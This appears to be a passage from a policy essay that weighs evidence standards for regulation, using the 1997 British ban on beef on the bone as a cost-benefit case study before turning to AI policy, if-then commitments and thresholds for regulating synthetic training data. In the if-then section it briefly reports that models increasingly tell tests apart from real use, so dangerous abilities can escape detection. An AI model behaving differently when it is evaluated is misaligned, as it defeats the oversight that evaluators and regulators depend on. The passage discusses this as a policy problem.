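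A developer can show that a particular fault is rare, but cannot prove that a model is safe in every respect. If n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. To show that a fault affects fewer than one answer in 10,000, a developer would therefore need about 30,000 tests with no failures. Testing a model on 30,000 everyday questions is fairly cheap, but it may be impossible to find 30,000 confirmed cases of a rare disease to test it on. The result would also apply only to the kind of question tested.

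The developer should usually produce the evidence, because it has the model, the data and the records. A regulator can require this without presuming that the model is dangerous, and can still be required to have good evidence itself before restricting what the developer sells.

Regulators should at least not stop companies from producing evidence. The beef company Creekstone Farms wanted to test its cattle for BSE so that it could sell to countries that required testing. The US Department of Agriculture prohibited private testing, and Creekstone sued and lost. The tests could detect infection only at a late stage, so a negative result on a young animal proved little, but the department could have required the company to explain this to buyers instead of prohibiting the tests. Aldy and Viscusi call the prohibition ill-considered, and add that American agencies never fully assessed the costs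 and benefits of any of their BSE rules.

### Beef on the bone

Britain may have been too cautious in December 1997. Government scientists had fed cattle large doses of infected material and found the BSE agent in the dorsal root ganglia, small clusters of nerve cells that stay with the backbone when a butcher cuts off the meat. They also found signs of it in bone marrow. SEAC called the risk very small. According to Hansard (1997), it gave ministers three options: publish the findings and let people choose, ban the sale of beef on the bone from cattle over six months old, or require official deboning of cattle slaughtered between 24 and 30 months.

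Jack Cunningham, agriculture minister in the new Labour government, published the advice and chose the ban "on a strictly precautionary basis". The ban took effect less than two weeks later. He sensibly learned from earlier failures of enforcement and rejected the narrower deboning rule, because butchers could not tell how old an animal had been.

SEAC's estimate of the risk was unusually precise. It expected only three of the about 2.2 million cattle sent for human consumption in 1998 to be close enough to the end of the incubation period to have infectious ganglia. It put the chance of one human case at 5 per cent and the chance of none at 95 per cent, according to a Lords debate in Hansard (1998). Lord Willoughby de Broke, who opposed the ban, calculated that the risk to each person in Britain was less than one in a billion. According to a later answer in Hansard (2001), the uncertainties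 were so large that the true number could have been anywhere from zero to ten.

If preventing a death is worth £2 million, removing a 5 per cent annual chance of one death is worth £100,000 a year. An opposition MP put the cost of the ban on beef on the bone at £25 million to set up and about £77 million a year (Hansard, 1999). The minister, Nick Brown, did not confirm the figures and replied that "our policy is not cost driven". The government later said that it had not estimated the cost to the industry (Hansard, 2000). The £77 million looks high, because *The long wait for beef on the bone* (Tasker, 1999) gives total sales of bone-in beef as £140 million a year, and butchers could still sell the same meat without the bone. But even if the true annual cost was a tenth of the MP's figure, it was 77 times the expected benefit.

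The ban would also have removed only part of the risk. SEAC had seen an assessment attributing 24 per cent of the infected ganglia to beef sold on the bone. The rest were ganglia that butchers could not remove in normal boning. If the worst estimate of ten deaths covered all the ganglia, the ban would have prevented about 2.4 of them, a benefit worth £4.8 million, which is less than a tenth of the cost the MP quoted.

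Ministers had two better arguments, one of which was consistency. In Hansard's *Beef Bones Regulations*, the junior minister Jeff Rooker told MPs that since 1989 governments had removed every tissue in which scientists had found the infection. In 1994 the previous government had banned calf intestines and thymus although SEAC thought the risk "minuscule". A rule like this is easy to explain and hard for an industry to argue with. But ministers following it would ban an infected tissue however little harm it did.

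The other argument was about trade. Lord Rea told the Lords that the ban would help persuade the rest of Europe to accept British beef again. Exports had been worth £700 million a year, so the ban would have paid for itself if it had raised the chance of recovering a year's exports by at least 11 percentage points. That might have justified the ban, but Brown later said that European diplomacy had nothing to do with it, and Tasker thought it had delayed the return of exports.

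Many people treated the ban with contempt. Shoppers stocked up on ribs and oxtail before it began, and only seven of 104 responses to the government's brief consultation supported it, according to the MP who led the Commons debate. The Chartered Institute of Environmental Health called it "practically unworkable". The Lords voted against it by 207 to 97.

The ban also outlasted much of its justification. In November 1998 SEAC concluded that the risk had fallen, but ministers kept the ban, as Hansard (1999) records. After the Chief Medical Officer reported that it was safe to lift the ban for shops and restaurants, they waited nearly three months, until 17 December 1999, because they wanted Scotland and Wales to act at the same time. They kept the ban on using the bones in manufactured food, including baby food.

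The government should probably have chosen this later policy in 1997. Lord Rea had objected that a warning alone would not protect people who bought sausages or mince without knowing what was in them. Restricting manufactured food would have met much of that objection, and people buying a rib of beef could have decided for themselves. The government deserves credit for publishing the risk, which MAFF had failed to do ten years earlier. But it was wrong to choose a measure out of proportion to that risk without deciding in advance what evidence would justify lifting it.

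### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

Policy-makers face a similar choice over AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

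In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that policy-makers should adopt strong measures, or "highly committal policy", only if the risks meet a high standard of evidence. Bommasani and colleagues developed the idea in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), arguing that evidence should guide policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence, for example by making companies disclose more about their safety practices.

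*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that a high standard of evidence can prevent regulators from ever getting the evidence they need. It distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, much like a ban on a food ingredient, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, much like a requirement for nutrition labels. The paper argues that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to introduce labels, because labels help provide that evidence.

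This distinction would have helped in 1987, when officials decided against making BSE notifiable. A duty to report cases is process regulation, so knowing little about the disease was a reason to impose one.

Casper and colleagues also explain why developers may not produce the evidence voluntarily. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A developer that tests its models thoroughly may therefore end up with more incriminating paperwork than a careless rival. If the law requires every developer to keep the same records, careful developers no longer have this disadvantage.

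They offer 15 measures of this kind, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. They argue that such rules would lead to heavier ones only if the information persuaded people that heavier rules were necessary. That is a good answer to companies that simply fear regulation, but it doesn't fully address cost, because process rules can be expensive. A week's delay for an outside assessment could matter a great deal to a small company, and a regulator can collect forms for years without reading them.

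The two sides are closer than the titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues want a high standard of evidence mainly for measures that commit governments to a course, and Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing such measures. Casper and colleagues also criticize the 2024 article for not disclosing that five of its writers had ties to companies that regulation might affect. The omission matters to how far readers trust the article, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. They also compare calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's tactics, a comparison that is fair only where the people calling for evidence resist attempts to collect it.

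Later work has mostly favoured collecting more evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which tries to summarise what AI researchers around the world agree on, asks policy-makers to establish "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for leading developers. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) would give a large role to the field's main research conference. It cites GRADE, a framework that health authorities use to move from evidence to decisions. Under GRADE, experts rate the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation, so they can firmly recommend an action on weak evidence, for instance when a disease is deadly and the treatment is fairly safe.

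### If-then commitments

People who disagree about a risk can sometimes agree in advance on what would change their minds. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment describes if-then commitments, in which a developer promises that if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, the developer will have certain protections in place before going further. A sceptic who expects no model to show that ability can accept the promise because they expect it to have little effect.

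In 1989, MAFF could have promised to tighten the offal rules if BSE infected a species that does not catch scrapie. The cat diagnosed in May 1990 would have met that condition.

The weakness of these if-then commitments is that someone has to detect when the triggering condition is met. According to Bengio and colleagues, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such measures remain voluntary, and companies can change the triggers they set for themselves.

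Any trigger for regulating synthetic data would need to allow for false alarms. Suppose a regulator requires a developer to investigate whenever a new medical model recognises a disease significantly less often than the old one. If the regulator tests 100 diseases, each with enough confirmed cases but a 2.5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the model will seem worse at recognising two or three of them even if nothing has changed. Repeating each failed test on new cases would remove nearly all of these false alarms. The regulator should therefore respond to a first bad result with a second test, and impose restrictions only if that result is also bad.

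### Thresholds for synthetic data

The same formula can rank the measures regulators might apply to synthetic training data. All the numbers in this table are assumptions to illustrate the method, not forecasts. They include a loss of £2 billion over ten years if a serious fault spreads unnoticed through medical models.

| Measure | Assumed cost | Assumed share of loss averted | Probability needed | Evidence that would justify it | Evidence that should end it |
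|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of synthetic data | £2 million | 5% | 2% | Experiments in which faults pass between models | Several years in which nobody uses the disclosures to find or trace a fault |
| Lineage records | £8 million | 10% | 4% | A fault that passes between commercial models | Proof that ordinary tests find such faults just as quickly without records |
| Tests across generations | £80 million | 40% | 10% | Repeated losses of rare cases or variety while average scores hold up | Several generations with no such loss, in tests large enough to find one |
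| Preserving human data | £100 million | 20% | 25% | Newer data that makes models worse, or human sources that are disappearing | Models that do equally well without the archive, including on rare cases |
| Limits on unchecked output in high-risk products | £600 million | 50% | 60% | Serious harm in realistic conditions that testing and mixed data do not prevent | A reliable check, or a training method that removes the fault |

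Suppose a regulator has read the experiments and thinks the probability of such a fault is between 5 and 20 per cent. Disclosure and lineage records are worthwhile anywhere in that range. Whether compulsory tests are worthwhile depends on the actual probability, so more research would be most useful for that decision. Limits on use would not be worthwhile at any probability in the range. A general cap on synthetic data, at an assumed cost of £3 billion, would not be worthwhile even if the fault were certain, because it would cost more than the whole loss.

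There is already enough evidence to justify the two cheapest measures. Researchers have repeatedly passed traits from one model to another, and Google DeepMind has traced unwanted behaviour from one Gemini model to another. Nobody has yet shown the kind of harm that would justify limits.

The table probably undervalues lineage records, because their main benefit is information. If the records had a 5 per cent chance of stopping a regulator from imposing a mistaken limit costing £600 million, that chance alone would be worth £30 million, nearly four times the assumed cost of the records.

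The order of the measures also matters. If tests across generations already avert 40 per cent of the loss, only £1.2 billion is left for a limit to reduce. At the same 50 per cent effectiveness, the limit would avert at most £600 million, which equals its cost, so its threshold would rise from 60 to 100 per cent. Introducing the cheaper measures first may therefore make the expensive ones no longer worthwhile.

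It may be worth starting to preserve human data earlier than its 25 per cent threshold suggests. Most of the assumed cost is for running the archive and giving companies access to it, which can wait. Copying pages costs less and has to happen before they disappear. If the archive later proves unnecessary, its managers could stop adding to it and keep what they have.

A narrower limit could also be justified much sooner. If tests confirm that a particular model passes on a dangerous fault to models trained on its answers, a regulator could stop developers from using those answers to train medical products. The regulator would then be almost certain of the fault, and developers would lose little because they could switch to another teacher model.

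Every restriction should have a review date and lapse then unless someone makes the case for renewing it. But a lack of reported faults should not count as evidence of safety. If developers could end a testing rule by reporting no faults, they would have a reason to run small tests that were unlikely to find any. The regulator should therefore set a minimum test size when it introduces the rule, before anyone knows the results.
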